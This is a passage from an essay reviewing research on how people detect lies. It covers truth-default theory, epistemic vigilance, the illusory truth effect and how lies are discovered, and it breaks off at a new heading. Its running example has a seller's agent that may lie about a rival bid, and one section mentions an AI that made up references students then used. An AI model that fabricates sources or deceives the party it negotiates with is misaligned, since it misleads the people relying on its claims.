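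People may also trust some speakers less than others by default. Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024), in *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*, analysed survey answers from 116,914 people. Most felt that others trusted them, but men, members of minorities in the United States, and people with less education or income were less likely to feel this. The survey measured how trusted people felt, not how often others believed them. If those feelings are accurate, a speaker's identity can weaken the truth-default before the speaker does anything to prompt doubt.

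### A few people tell most of the lies

Fricker's argument for constant monitoring began from the premise that lying is common. Graham cites two very high popular estimates, 10 to 200 lies a day from a widely watched talk and three lies per ten minutes of conversation from a television show's website. The show's figure came from an experiment on students getting to know each other. Among the students whom the researchers had asked to seem likeable or competent, 40% told no lies, and the average of three applied only to the other 60%.

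The best-known count of everyday lies is a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and colleagues. For a week, 77 students and 70 members of the local community recorded every attempt they made to mislead someone, except for saying a polite "fine" when asked how they were. The students averaged 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. Most of the lies were unplanned and not very serious, and people told them more often to win esteem or affection than to gain money.

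Lies are spread much less evenly than these averages suggest. In a commercial survey, Serota and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, defining a lie broadly as any intentional attempt to mislead. The average was 1.65, in line with the diaries. But 59.9% reported no lies, while 5.3% told half of all the lies reported, averaging nearly 16 each. The top 1% accounted for 22.7%.

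Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, found the same lopsided distribution when they reanalysed a British survey of 2,980 adults, who reported an average of 1.66 white lies and 0.41 "big lies" a day. They wanted to know whether heavy liars form a separate group. If everyone lied independently and at the same low rate, they reasoned, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The full sample varied far more than that. They removed the heaviest liars step by step until the variance of the remainder matched its mean, which left people who told zero to four lies a day. The 289 people they had removed, 9.7% of the sample, averaged 9.18 lies a day and, by these figures, told about 43% of all the lies reported.

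The procedure is a sensible way to choose a cut-off, but it doesn't prove that "prolific liars" are a distinct kind of person. Removing enough of the highest values from almost any lopsided distribution will bring its variance down to its mean. The finding that lying is very unevenly spread doesn't depend on the cut-off.

That finding relies on people's reports of their own lying, and a few very high answers strongly affect it. One American reported 53 lies in a day, an answer that could easily come from someone joking or careless. A Dutch study that Serota and Levine describe offers some independent support for the reports. People who had answered the lying question later rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Those who had admitted to more lies also reported higher rolls (a correlation of 0.39), so the answers seem to track real dishonesty, though loosely.

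A survey about a single day also can't distinguish a habitual liar from a usually honest person who lied more than usual that day. To separate the two, researchers in the United States had hundreds of students record their lies for 91 consecutive days. According to BBC Science Focus' *How to catch a pathological liar in the act*, a minority of prolific liars told a disproportionate number of the 116,366 lies. The pattern isn't limited to English-speaking countries. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists a set of seven studies from five continents on the same long-tailed distribution.

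Most speakers lie less often than the average and a few lie much more, so the average rate of lying describes hardly any individual speaker. The rate also depends on the situation. In the diaries, students lied in about one social interaction in three, although each interaction also contains many honest statements. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that between 28% and 75% of job interviews contain outright lies. A sale between strangers is probably more like a job interview than a chat among friends, so a buyer can't assume that the everyday figures apply.

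### How the share of lies changes accuracy

Hee Sun Park and Levine published a simple model in 2001 of how accuracy depends on the base rate:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, an even mix gives the usual laboratory result:

(0.5 × 61%) + (0.5 × 47%) = 54%

If only one message in ten is a lie, the same judge does better:

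(0.9 × 61%) + (0.1 × 47%) = 59.6%

The judge has not become any more skilled. There are simply more truths, and the judge is better at truths.

A person who never leaves the truth-default believes every message, and so gets every truth right and every lie wrong. This listener scores 50% when half the messages are lies and 90% when one in ten is. With one lie in ten, the average judge, who assesses each message, is about 30 percentage points less accurate than this listener. The average judge does better only when lies make up more than about 45% of messages. Experiments normally set the share at 50%, which is one of the few conditions under which ordinary human lie detection is more accurate than believing everything.

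The 10% that the believer gets wrong includes every lie, though. The model counts all errors equally, but a buyer may care much more about one false service record than about nine true remarks. The model also treats accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies as fixed, whatever the share of lies. Serota and Levine say that experiments varying that share have strongly supported the model, but both accuracy rates would change if listeners noticed that lies had become common and grew more suspicious.

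The gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies is called the veracity effect, because accuracy depends on whether the message is true. It follows from truth bias. When half the messages are true, the average judge calls 57% of all messages true. Someone who called 57% of messages true at random would get 57% of truths and 43% of lies right, the same 14-point gap. Judges' modest ability to tell lies from truths adds four points to each figure and leaves the gap unchanged.

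*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the equal split of truths and lies used in nearly all the studies. The 54% average accuracy holds only for that split, and the same judges would score higher among honest people and lower among liars.

### Reid and Burge on trusting testimony

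Philosophers defended something like the truth-default long before these experiments. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described two matching dispositions. The "principle of veracity" is people's natural inclination to say what they believe, and the "principle of credulity" is their natural inclination to believe what others tell them. Reid thought that even the greatest liars speak the truth a hundred times for every lie. Levine's claims about speakers and listeners closely match Reid's two principles.

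Reid also argued that trust is natural, not learned. If people learned from experience to trust others, children would trust least and adults most. Reid observed instead that small children believe nearly anything and become more cautious as they experience deceit.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that they understand, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He held that they don't first need evidence that the speaker is honest. This is the anti-reductionist position that Fricker opposes. Burge's "stronger reasons" play much the same part as Levine's triggers.

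But Burge's claim is about what a hearer has a right to believe, while Levine's is about what hearers do. A dishonest setting would also affect their defences of trust differently. Burge reasons that an intelligible message seems to come from a rational source, and that rational sources can be presumed to aim at truth. Evidence of widespread lying could override that presumption, but the presumption doesn't depend on how often people lie, as Levine's defence does. In a market where most claims were false, believing by default would mostly produce false beliefs, and Levine says that suspicion helps where deception is pervasive.

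### Belief as an informed guess

The psychologist Chris Street agrees that people usually believe what they hear, but denies that this is a default. In *First Person*, he argues that people have no built-in tendency to believe others, and that they make informed judgements and settle on "true" more often than "lie". This is called the adaptive lie detector account, or ALIED. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) is a joint comparison of the two rivals' views.

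In *ALIED*, Street (2015) divides the information a listener can use into two kinds. Individuating information is about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail in a story. Context-general information applies across statements, such as knowing that most people are honest, that salespeople often lie, or that a particular person rarely lies. The better the individuating information, the less a listener uses the general kind. Since clues about a particular statement are usually poor, people fall back on what they know about the setting. In most settings speakers are honest, so the sensible guess is "true". Where people expect lies, the same process should make them lean towards "lie".

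Some of the evidence fits this well. Judges who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" showed the usual truth bias, but the bias shrank when Street and a colleague let them answer "unsure", as one would expect if many of the "true" verdicts were guesses. Street also reports that children as young as four use good evidence about a particular claim when they have it, rather than believing everything. This is evidence against the strongest version of Reid's observation, though a child who trusts by nature could still learn by age four to notice good evidence.

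Another experiment is a problem for Street's account. Judges who knew whether a speaker had a motive to lie, which in that experiment always showed whether the speaker was lying, were almost always right. When they could also observe the speaker's behaviour, a poor clue, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. Street replies that both clues concern the particular statement, and that the account makes no claim about how people combine such clues. In defending the account this way, Street admits a large gap in it.

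Street's main complaint about truth-default theory is that the list of triggers is open-ended. Anything that leads someone to disbelieve a message can count as a trigger after the fact, which makes the theory hard to refute. This is only partly fair. An experimenter can add or remove a visible motive, or a contradiction, and see whether suspicion follows. But no experiment could show that a listener became suspicious *without* a trigger. (Others object that a listener must already be vigilant to notice a trigger at all.)

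The clearest test that Street proposes uses Park and Levine's model. Researchers would put participants in a setting where they expect most speakers to lie, give them no good clues, and vary the share of lies. If the lean towards "true" is a default, accuracy should fall as lies become more common. With Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% of truths and 47% of lies judged correctly, it would fall to 48.4% when nine messages in ten are lies. Street predicts that accuracy will instead rise with the share of lies. If the two averages were swapped, for example, it would rise from 48.4% at one lie in ten to 59.6% at nine in ten.

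The evidence on this point conflicts. Street cites studies in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie to them, tend to judge that people are lying. Levine reports that he has never seen this bias in his own data, even among people he had made suspicious, and Street acknowledges that raising suspicion sometimes only weakens truth bias. Both may be right about the people they describe, because a warning that a speaker may be lying is a much weaker reason for doubt than years of interviewing suspects.

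The accounts also differ on whether doubt takes more effort than belief. In 2015 Street wasn't sure whether truth-default theory implied that it does, but Levine has since written that suspicion and doubt "require activation and cognitive effort". Street expects the harder judgement to be whichever one goes against the listener's expectations. He cites experiments in which people judged statements false as quickly as true, and others in which suspicious people made about as many "lie" judgements whether or not they had to do a second mental task at the same time.

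These results favour Street, but the participants knew that they had to judge truth or falsity, and on Levine's view that had already suspended their default of believing. A fairer test would never mention honesty. Researchers could give people a task in a setting that the participants know is full of false messages, and watch whether they act on those messages. If they act on them without ever thinking of deception, that would support Levine's account, whereas discounting them would support Street's.

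### AI output and fact-checking

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI. He opens with students who used references that an AI had made up, and with a series of experiments on using AI to detect deception. He argues that most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the gold standard for finding out when it isn't. But people don't consider whether something is true until a trigger makes them, which leaves them open to misinformation.

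A reference invented by an AI can easily avoid every trigger on Levine's list. The software has no obvious motive to deceive, and its tone is confident. The author, title and year fit together, and few readers know the literature well enough to notice that the article doesn't exist. Nothing prompts readers to look it up, although anyone who did would find out in a minute.

Fact-checkers can prompt doubt when nothing else does, provided that they are reliable. Markowitz and colleagues compared two American fact-checking organisations on statements by Donald Trump during his first term as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, *The Washington Post* had also checked 77.4%, and the two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading. This agreement is less impressive because the *Post*'s database contained only statements that it had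 already found false or misleading. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how often fact-checkers wrongly rate true statements as false or misleading.

An automated fact-checker could check far more claims than journalists can, so it could prompt doubt far more often. But its verdicts are messages too, so people who believe by default will tend to accept them, even when they're wrong.

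## Filtering every message by source and content

A listener who believes by default is easy to exploit, because a liar only has to avoid raising suspicion. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that communication could not have survived among such listeners, and that people assess everything they hear, usually without noticing.

### Why listeners would need a filter

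The argument starts from what speakers and listeners each get out of communicating:

1. Speaking and listening both take effort, so people do neither without expecting some benefit.
2. Listeners benefit from true and relevant information. Speakers benefit when listeners think or act as the speakers want, and a false statement sometimes achieves this better than a true one.
3. If lies cost listeners more than they gained from honest information, they would do better to ignore what people said, and speakers would then have no reason to say it. Communication can last only if both sides gain from it overall.
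4. Communication has lasted, even between people with conflicting interests. Listeners must therefore be able to adjust their trust well enough to come out ahead.

The last step is the most doubtful, because listeners would also come out ahead if most speakers were honest for reasons of their own.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust one another enough to pass at close quarters because they all pay a little attention to where the others are heading, and more when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

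Experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi fit this account. Harkness (2020), reviewing a book by Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, reports that the participants who thought best of other people were also the best at working out whom to trust. If they had trusted blindly, they should have been the worst. Harkness suggests that people learn to judge others by trusting them and sometimes regretting it. Or people who judge others well may trust more because it is less risky for them. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to spotting lies, since trusting people do no better or worse than others in lie-detection experiments.

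### Judging the speaker and the claim

A reliable speaker must be competent and also benevolent, meaning willing to share what they know with this listener. Both qualities depend on the topic and the occasion. In Sperber and colleagues' example, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, the workshop's agent could reasonably believe what the seller's agent says about the machine's weight but doubt what it says about the rival bid.

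Judging every speaker afresh on every topic takes a lot of thought, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very fast. In one experiment, ratings of how trustworthy faces looked after a tenth of a second correlated closely (0.73) with ratings made with no time limit. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness almost at once, but their speed doesn't show that they judge accurately. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), points out that people tend to trust those with baby faces, though there is no apparent reason to think such people are more honest.

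To assess the claim itself, a listener has to compare it with what they already believe, but comparing it with everything they know would take far too long. Sperber and colleagues propose that understanding a message already brings some related beliefs to mind, and the listener can check the message against those with little extra effort. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. As you make sense of this, you remember that doctors train for many years, and you notice the conflict without searching for it. You then have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job, whichever you trust less.

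This kind of checking takes little effort, but it misses false claims that conflict only with things the listener isn't thinking about at the time.

A speaker who expects doubt can also argue from things the listener already accepts, so that the listener needn't take the conclusion on trust. Mercier and Sperber think that people evolved the ability to reason in order to convince others and to judge other people's attempts to convince them. This would explain why people argue so one-sidedly for their own views. It also fits evidence that people assess other people's reasoning better than their own. The philosophers Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, accept that evidence but say that the difference disappears on subjects people care deeply about.

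### Do people reject too much?

Mercier calls these mechanisms "open vigilance" because they also allow people to accept a surprising claim when the speaker is well informed or the argument is good. He says people weigh whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker is likely to know, and whether the speaker has their interests at heart. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that this leads them to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. He thinks people err more often by rejecting too much than by rejecting too little. He finds only weak evidence of gullibility in responses to propaganda, brainwashing, advertising and fake news, where one would expect the most of it.

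A meta-analysis of how people judge news supports him. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so they erred towards disbelief.

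Judges in lie-detection experiments are much less accurate than people rating news stories, and they lean towards belief rather than disbelief. They probably do worse because a news story can conflict with what a reader knows, while a stranger's account of a holiday rarely can. The news raters' lean towards disbelief is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to answer "true", although on Levine's view people who are rating accuracy have already left the truth-default. Fact-checkers had also picked out the false stories, which may be easier to recognise than the false claims people meet in ordinary life.

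Porot and Mandelbaum object that Mercier's case about fake news relies entirely on pro-Trump articles from 2015 and 2016. They point to Nigeria's 2019 election, when fact-checkers called their own efforts "a drop in the ocean". They also cite research in four Sahel countries, where false stories about French troops had spread widely on WhatsApp. WhatsApp users there were more hostile to France than non-users, and frequent users more so than infrequent ones. The stories may have changed people's minds, or they may have appealed to people who already disliked France, as Mercier would expect.

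### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people briefly believe every claim while understanding it and can check it only afterwards, an idea he traced to Spinoza. On the rival view, associated with Descartes, people can understand a claim before deciding whether to accept it.

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the two views with invented vocabulary. Participants who thought they were learning Hopi, a Native American language, read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". The signal TRUE or FALSE appeared shortly after each sentence, and on some trials the experimenters distracted participants while they were taking in the signal. If people first believe a sentence and need effort to reject it, distraction should make them remember false sentences as true, but not true ones as false. Distracted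 participants did misremember false sentences as true far more often than the reverse.

In a later experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, participants read police reports in which some statements were labelled false, and then recommended prison terms. Distracted readers recommended longer terms when the false statements made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when they made it look better. Readers who could concentrate were less affected. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, they recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look better.

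Sperber and colleagues reply that the Hopi experiment gave participants no reason to care whether its statements were true. Nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so someone who missed the signal might guess "true" because the sentence at least asserted something.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore used some statements that are informative even when they are false. If you learn that "Patrick is a good father" is false, for example, you can infer a good deal about Patrick. Distraction no longer made people forget that statements like this were false, but it still did when knowing that a statement was false gave them little information.

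In a second experiment, participants read a statement and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. They were faster to recognise words that the statement implied if they knew the statement was true than if they knew it was false or didn't know either way. If people automatically believed what they read, a statement of unknown truth should have had the same effect as a true one.

Porot and Mandelbaum still argue that people automatically believe any claim they take in. In their view, this happens because acceptance is the mind's default, while rejection requires a separate mechanism that needs attention. They think this makes evolutionary sense because animals formed beliefs from perception, which seldom misleads them, long before anyone could lie in words. They also reject the guessing explanation, arguing that its supporters usually rely on studies without distraction, and that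 distraction makes rejection harder.

They also cite more recent findings. A single earlier exposure to a fake headline roughly doubled the share of "true" responses, even when people had seen a warning on it. Fact-checks also work better just after a headline than alongside it, as one would expect if people need spare attention to reject a claim.

None of this rules out vigilance. Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that vigilance could be the rejection mechanism, but they deny that people use it all the time. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* (Mayo, 2024) reviews evidence that people can also reject information spontaneously. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people can do so when they expect others to mislead them.

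Hasson and colleagues' results fit poorly with the strong claim that people believe everything they understand. They are compatible with the weaker claim that people often fail to reject falsehoods when they are distracted or have nothing at stake. A human buyer has something at stake in every claim about the machine, but may well be distracted.

### What repetition does to belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as obscure trivia. Later they rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones, and give the repeated ones higher ratings.

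*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that researchers had left some weak results unpublished. After correction for this, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect varied a good deal between studies, and differences in design explained about 37% of that variation. Much depended on what task people were doing when they first saw a statement, how long they saw it, and whether it was labeled true or false.

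Repetition is usually thought to make a statement seem true because it makes the statement easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) tests this explanation with a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and produces a judgement. People read repeated statements faster and leaned towards answering "true" to them. When the researchers included reading time in the analysis, evidence for "true" also built up faster. Repetition therefore works partly by shifting bias, as signal detection theory defines it.

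Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation is that mere exposure causes belief. But by the time participants rate the new statements, they have read those too. If a single reading produced full belief, a second could add nothing, so this explanation works only if belief grows with each exposure.

The effect is also hard to reconcile with the vigilance account. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that it appears regardless of the statement's source, and even when people know the relevant facts or can earn money for accuracy. But researchers usually choose statements that participants can't compare with anything they know, so participants have little basis for checking the content. Repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. In one study, explicitly labeling a statement "false" removed the effect, though labeling it as disputed by fact-checkers did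 little.

Warnings seem to help only if they come early. In the published *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis, a reviewer cites experiments in which a warning reduced the effect of repetition when people received it before first reading the statements, but not when they received it just before rating them. If the seller's agent mentions the 900 bid in six messages, a human buyer may find it more believable by the sixth even though the evidence has not improved, so it is best to mark the claim as unverified when it first arrives.

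### Honest speakers or vigilant listeners

Michaelian agrees that people watch for deception but doubts that this helps them much. He accuses Sperber and colleagues of confusing evidence that listeners watch for deception with evidence that they detect it. The experiments on faces, for example, show that people form quick and stable impressions, but not that those impressions are accurate.

He makes the same complaint about the experiments on children. In studies by Olivier Mascaro and Sperber, three-year-olds preferred to believe a puppet they had heard was kind over one they had heard was mean. Children of four and over could also infer that the opposite of what a "big liar" puppet said was true. But an adult had told the children about the puppets beforehand, so the experiments didn't test whether they could spot a liar they knew nothing about, which adults do only slightly better than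 chance.

Michaelian reasons that if listeners are so bad at detecting lies and still benefit from communication, most speakers must be honest. He argues that lies are fairly rare because lying takes mental effort, causes guilt and, if discovered, damages the speaker's reputation. Listeners therefore do well to believe by default. Constant checking would take up their attention and often be rude. Michaelian thinks that listeners check consciously, and usually successfully, when something seems odd, but that this happens too rarely to explain why testimony is reliable.

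Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. He and his colleagues had suggested in 2010 that most communication is honest partly because vigilant listeners leave fewer situations in which lying benefits the speaker.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a false service record would earn the seller an extra 100 if the buyer never found out, and would earn nothing and cost 400 in lost business if the buyer did. If *p* is the chance that the buyer finds out, lying pays only if:

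100 × (1 − *p*) > 400 × *p*

This means *p* must be below 0.2. A buyer who catches one lie in four is a poor lie detector, but this seller would still do better to tell the truth. Sellers would then seldom lie, so buyers would seldom catch anyone, and an observer might conclude that the buyers' checks had no effect.

The lie-detection results therefore can't settle the dispute. They count heavily against the idea that listeners catch liars by watching their behavior, but Sperber and colleagues had conceded that detecting lies that way is hard. The standard experiments also exclude most of the other evidence a vigilant listener would use.

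Michaelian's argument that lying is rare is partly circular. He reasons that lying must be rare because communication survives even though people are bad at detecting lies, but this assumes that other forms of vigilance don't keep communication going. Surveys in which most people report telling few or no lies independently support his conclusion but can't show why most people are honest, and he admits that this evidence is limited.

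Some of the disagreement is about what to call vigilance. Michaelian accepts that liars fear exposure, and that lies often come out later through physical evidence or other people. He treats discovering lies this way as ordinary sensitivity to evidence, and reserves "vigilance" for catching lies as they happen. For Sperber and colleagues, vigilance towards the source includes remembering who has been unreliable. If a buyer refuses to deal with a seller who lied last year, they would call that vigilance, while Michaelian would call it a social penalty for lying.

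It is still unclear how much honesty depends on listeners. The guilt and mental effort of lying would keep some people honest even if listeners believed everything. But a bad reputation deters liars only if listeners discover lies and remember who told them.

### Noticing a trigger

Sperber and colleagues ask how people who believe by default could recognise when to doubt without already being vigilant. Michaelian replies that the attention listeners already give a speaker to understand them is enough to notice, say, that the speaker has suddenly become very nervous, so listeners don't need a separate monitoring process.

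This answer works better for some triggers than for others. A third party's warning arrives as a separate message. But the listener may notice a contradiction while working out what a message means, which is how Sperber and colleagues say checks on content work. For contradictions, then, the two sides describe much the same process but disagree about whether it counts as monitoring.

A motive to lie is harder to notice in this way. The sentence "Another buyer has offered 900" contains nothing odd or contradictory. To see the motive, the buyer has to consider what the seller gains by being believed, which isn't necessary for understanding the sentence. If people reliably notice such motives, they must be keeping track of speakers' interests all along, as the vigilance account holds. But they may not, given the evidence that people often don't consider whether a well-known politician is telling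 the truth.

Researchers could help settle this by giving listeners the same messages from a speaker who profits if they believe them and from one who doesn't, without mentioning honesty, and measuring how much the listeners act on each. If listeners discounted the interested speaker's claims even while distracted, they would probably be tracking motives automatically. If they did so only when they had time to think, Michaelian's account of occasional, deliberate checking would fit better.

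### If lying cost nothing

If speakers felt no guilt, found lying as easy as telling the truth, and never met the same listener twice, the loss of 400 in the calculation above would fall to zero, and lying would benefit them whenever it had any chance of success.

On Michaelian's account, lying should then become common, because everything that kept it rare is gone. Listeners would keep believing for a while, since a liar who feels no strain gives them nothing odd to notice. Once lies had harmed them enough, they would stop listening, and communication would collapse. Michaelian allows that a strong truth bias may have worked better in small groups, where lies tended to come out later, than it does among people who often deal with strangers only once.

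Sperber's account also implies that people would lie more, but that listeners would respond by paying closer attention, as pedestrians do in a rough crowd. Listeners couldn't go by a speaker's record, but they could still consider what the speaker wants and compare each claim with what they know. A lie that a listener is sure to catch gains the speaker nothing, even if there is no penalty for telling it. People could therefore keep exchanging claims they can check or support with arguments, while ignoring those that rest only on the word of someone with a reason to lie.

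The difference should show up in what people lie about. Suppose the buyer can look up the service date but can't confirm the rival bid. If listeners seldom check without a prompt, as Michaelian thinks, sellers should lie about both. If listeners check constantly, as Sperber thinks, sellers should mostly tell the truth about the service date and lie about the bid.

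## Judging what is said and checking it against outside evidence

A buyer who can look up the service date doesn't need to decide whether the seller seems honest. Levine and several other researchers think people catch most of the lies they do catch in roughly this way, by working out what a message means in its context and comparing it with evidence the speaker doesn't control. Levine thinks this is compatible with believing by default, since the evidence can turn up later.

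### Cues, demeanour and content

Researchers often use "cue" to mean anything about a speaker that might separate lies from truths. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, uses the word only for specific behaviours that an observer can count or time. Cues tend to occur together, and listeners perceive them together as demeanour. Content is the meaning of what the speaker says, which an observer can't count.

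Suppose the seller's agent writes, "The mechanic replaced both drive belts on 12 March." A buyer could count cues by noting that the sentence contains a part, a number and a date, or judge the content by asking whether this machine has two drive belts and whether they would wear out after so few hours of use. Unlike counting cues, judging the content requires knowledge of the machine.

Levine advises interviewers to ignore both cues and demeanour. He accepts that they carry some information on average, noting that four of the five most diagnostic indicators in DePaulo and colleagues' meta-analysis were matters of demeanour, such as seeming nervous or uncertain, and the fifth was the number of details. But he objects that they mislead predictably about certain people. An honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. Levine himself has no visual memory, so he couldn't honestly give a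 visually detailed account of something he had seen, and an interviewer who counted such details would hold that against him.

Plausibility is harder to classify. DePaulo and colleagues treated it as a cue, as does the psychologist Aldert Vrij. Levine disagrees because a claim's plausibility depends on what the listener knows. He gives the example of an article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. A newcomer would see only a poor score, but Levine has reason to question it because he knows that the figure is three standard deviations below the average of published studies and that few mechanisms could push accuracy below chance.

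This is partly a dispute about a word, but it has practical consequences. If plausibility is a cue, a designer can have raters score it, find the best cut-off and apply it to new speakers. If Levine is right, a plausibility score is only as good as the rater's knowledge, and raters have to revise it whenever they learn new facts. His account may also explain why the judges in Hartwig and Bond's data relied so heavily on plausibility and gained so little from it. Judges who know nothing about a speaker's circumstances can compare a story only with what usually happens, and a liar can easily invent an ordinary story. The drawback of Levine's position is that it's hard to refute, since he can blame any failed judgement of plausibility on too little context.

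### How people say they discovered lies

In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 American students to recall a lie that someone had told them and explain how they had found out. Eight students couldn't think of one. Graham gives the most common answers:

| How the student discovered the lie | Share |
|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
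| Physical evidence | 18% |
| A confession | 14% |
| The speaker's behaviour | 2% |

Graham gives the examples of a woman who says she was ill at home, until a friend mentions seeing her at the county fair that day, and a man who says he has given up smoking but leaves cigarette butts in his car. Such discoveries take time. About 4% of the lies came out within an hour and about 46% within a week, while another 38% took between a week and a year. The students caught only three lies (1.5%) as they were being told and from the speaker's behaviour.

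But people can't recall lies they never discovered, so these figures cover only discovered lies and don't show how likely each method is to catch a lie. A lie that leaves a receipt or a witness is more likely to be discovered, and so to enter the survey. People may also count a lie as discovered only once something has confirmed it, which would leave out correct hunches they never followed up. Park and colleagues warned against putting much weight on the percentages because neither the students nor the lies were a random sample.

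Liars' own reports give some idea of how many lies the survey misses. In the 1996 diary study, participants said at the end of the week whether anyone had discovered their lies. According to Graham, about 23% of the college students' lies and 15% of the community members' lies had been discovered. As far as these participants knew, most of their lies had worked, though some would have come out later, and liars don't always know when someone has seen through them. Most lies can therefore go undiscovered even if outside evidence accounts for most of the discoveries.

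Evidence from third parties also requires trust. The student who learned about the fair had to believe one friend over another. But corroboration lets a listener rely on someone with less reason to lie.

Masip and Herrero (2015), in *Police Detection of Deception*, repeated the study in Spain with 22 police officers and 22 other members of the community. They first asked how lies can be detected, and then how each person had discovered a real one. The officers described one lie from work and one from private life. Despite the officers' years of hearing lies, both groups answered the general question mostly with behaviour, but said they had discovered real lies mostly through evidence, third parties and other facts from outside the conversation.

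Most of the lies told to the officers came from strangers, while most of those told to the other group came from people close to them. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing the liar, although 44 people are too few to settle this.

In a later study, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked 70 Spanish students, two-thirds of them in criminology, the same two kinds of question. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, mentions of contextual information rose from an average of 0.3 in the general answer to 1.8 in the account of the real lie, while mentions of behaviour fell from 4.8 to 3.1. This is the same shift as before, but these students still mentioned behaviour more often than contextual information.

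Sánchez and Masip think that many students listed what made them suspicious as well as what proved the lie. One student noticed that a friend kept giving vague answers about a visit to the doctor, so the student asked the friend's sister, who said that the friend was having tests for suspected breast cancer. The friend eventually admitted it. Behaviour may therefore be a useful reason to investigate, even if it is poor proof of a lie. But the students' stories all end with a discovered lie, so they don't show how often people investigate a vague answer and find nothing wrong.

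### How much context helps

In 2010, Blair, Levine and Shaw tested whether context helps people detect lies. Masip and Herrero summarise the eight experiments in *New approaches in deception detection II. Active interviewing strategies and contextual information*. Judges were right 57% of the time when they saw only a speaker's behaviour and 75% of the time when they also received information about the context.

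Judges without context recognised 63% of truths and 52% of lies. With context, they recognised 74% of truths and 75% of lies. These averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.38 to about 1.32 and that judges no longer lean towards answering "true". Unlike suspicion alone, context improved accuracy on both truths and lies.

Blair and colleagues divide useful context into three categories, which the sale of the machine can illustrate:

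- Contradictions with facts the listener has. The seller's agent says that the machine has never left the workshop, but the buyer's agent has found a hire advertisement for it.
- Knowledge of what is normal, including a person's habits and the laws of physics. A full service takes two days, and the seller says this one took an hour.
- Telling facts that fit neither of these. In Blair and colleagues' own example, money regularly disappears from a company except while one employee is on holiday.

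The experimenters gave the judges the relevant facts, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how often people would find those facts themselves or recognise them among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Accuracy is a little lower when judges rely on their own knowledge. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about matters on their own campus.

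People watch the speaker even when they have good context. When a speaker's incentive reveals the lie, as in the experiment that posed a problem for Street's account, judges do worse if they can also see the speaker.

### Counting details that someone could check

Details make a liar's story convincing, but each one gives the listener something to check. The verifiability approach, which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher published in 2014, tries to exploit this. A liar should prefer details that nobody can check, such as "I went for a long walk alone", to ones that somebody can, such as "I paid by card at the station café". The interviewer counts the checkable details and becomes more suspicious if there are few.

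Levine regards this as another cue, though one that depends partly on content. The method scores a message on whether someone could in principle check its details, not on what the details are or whether they're true. A message with a mechanic's name, a date and an invoice number scores well even if the seller invented all three.

The number of details a speaker gives is informative only while speakers fear that someone will check them. A seller who learns that the buyer only counts details can supply as many names and numbers as the buyer likes. Levine advises checking the details themselves and keeping those that nobody can check yet in case evidence turns up later. The buyer's agent can still use the count to see how much material it has for checking.

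### Keeping evidence back

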